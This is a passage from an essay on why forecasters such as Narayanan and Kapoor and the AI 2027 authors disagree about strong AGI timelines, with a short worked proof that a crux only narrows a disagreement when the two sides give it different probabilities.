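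They disagree about what happens after that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think nobody can develop strong AGI inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI can do AI research without people. This disagreement remains if both sides stop using the word "AGI", so it isn't about what the word means. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view of AI will have failed if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

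When AI systems saturated ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, neither group had much reason to move towards the other's view, given what they had agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that this could happen, and that benchmarks are poor measures of whether AI can do a job.

Math helps explain why their search was so frustrating. Suppose Cleo gives strong AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and Dan gives it 10%. Both think there is an even chance that AI will book flights reliably by 2029. If it does, Cleo will move to 80% and Dan to 15%. If it doesn't, Cleo will move to 40% and Dan to 5%. They are 50 points apart now and will end up either 65 or 35 points apart, which averages 50.

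The numbers don't matter. Let a and b be their forecasts now, q the chance they both give to success at booking flights, a₁ and b₁ their forecasts if AI succeeds, and a₀ and b₀ their forecasts if it fails. Since consistent people's possible future forecasts must average out to their present ones,

q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b

If two people give a near-term event the same probability, they can't expect it to bring them closer on average. One result may do so, but the other would then push them further apart. (If a result would make them swap places, the average gap actually grows.)

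A crux is therefore useful only if the two people give it different probabilities. If Cleo thinks reliable booking is 80% likely and Dan thinks it's 20% likely, each can expect the result to move the other toward their own view. A bet requires the same difference, which is a good reason to look for bets even if nobody cares about the money.

One possible crux is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. In a passage that Kapoor and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect it to lead to a rapid gain in abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to hold it back. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is relevant but doesn't settle the question.

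The two groups could still interpret the same acceleration differently. In *AI Timelines*, Erdil gives a lot of weight to forecasts based on computing power, but he thinks they probably leave out important things and that there isn't enough evidence for such extraordinary predictions. Someone who assumes that the world usually changes slowly will ask for more evidence than someone who starts from the growth in computing power. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their sceptics and the concerned group had similarly different starting points. No test due by 2030 can show which starting point was right, though a series of failed predictions should count against either.

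A crux can also resolve too late to be useful. If AI begins to improve itself as fast as Kokotajlo expects, Narayanan and Kapoor may find out only a few months before everyone else that they were wrong. Kapoor and colleagues say they are still working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures earlier.
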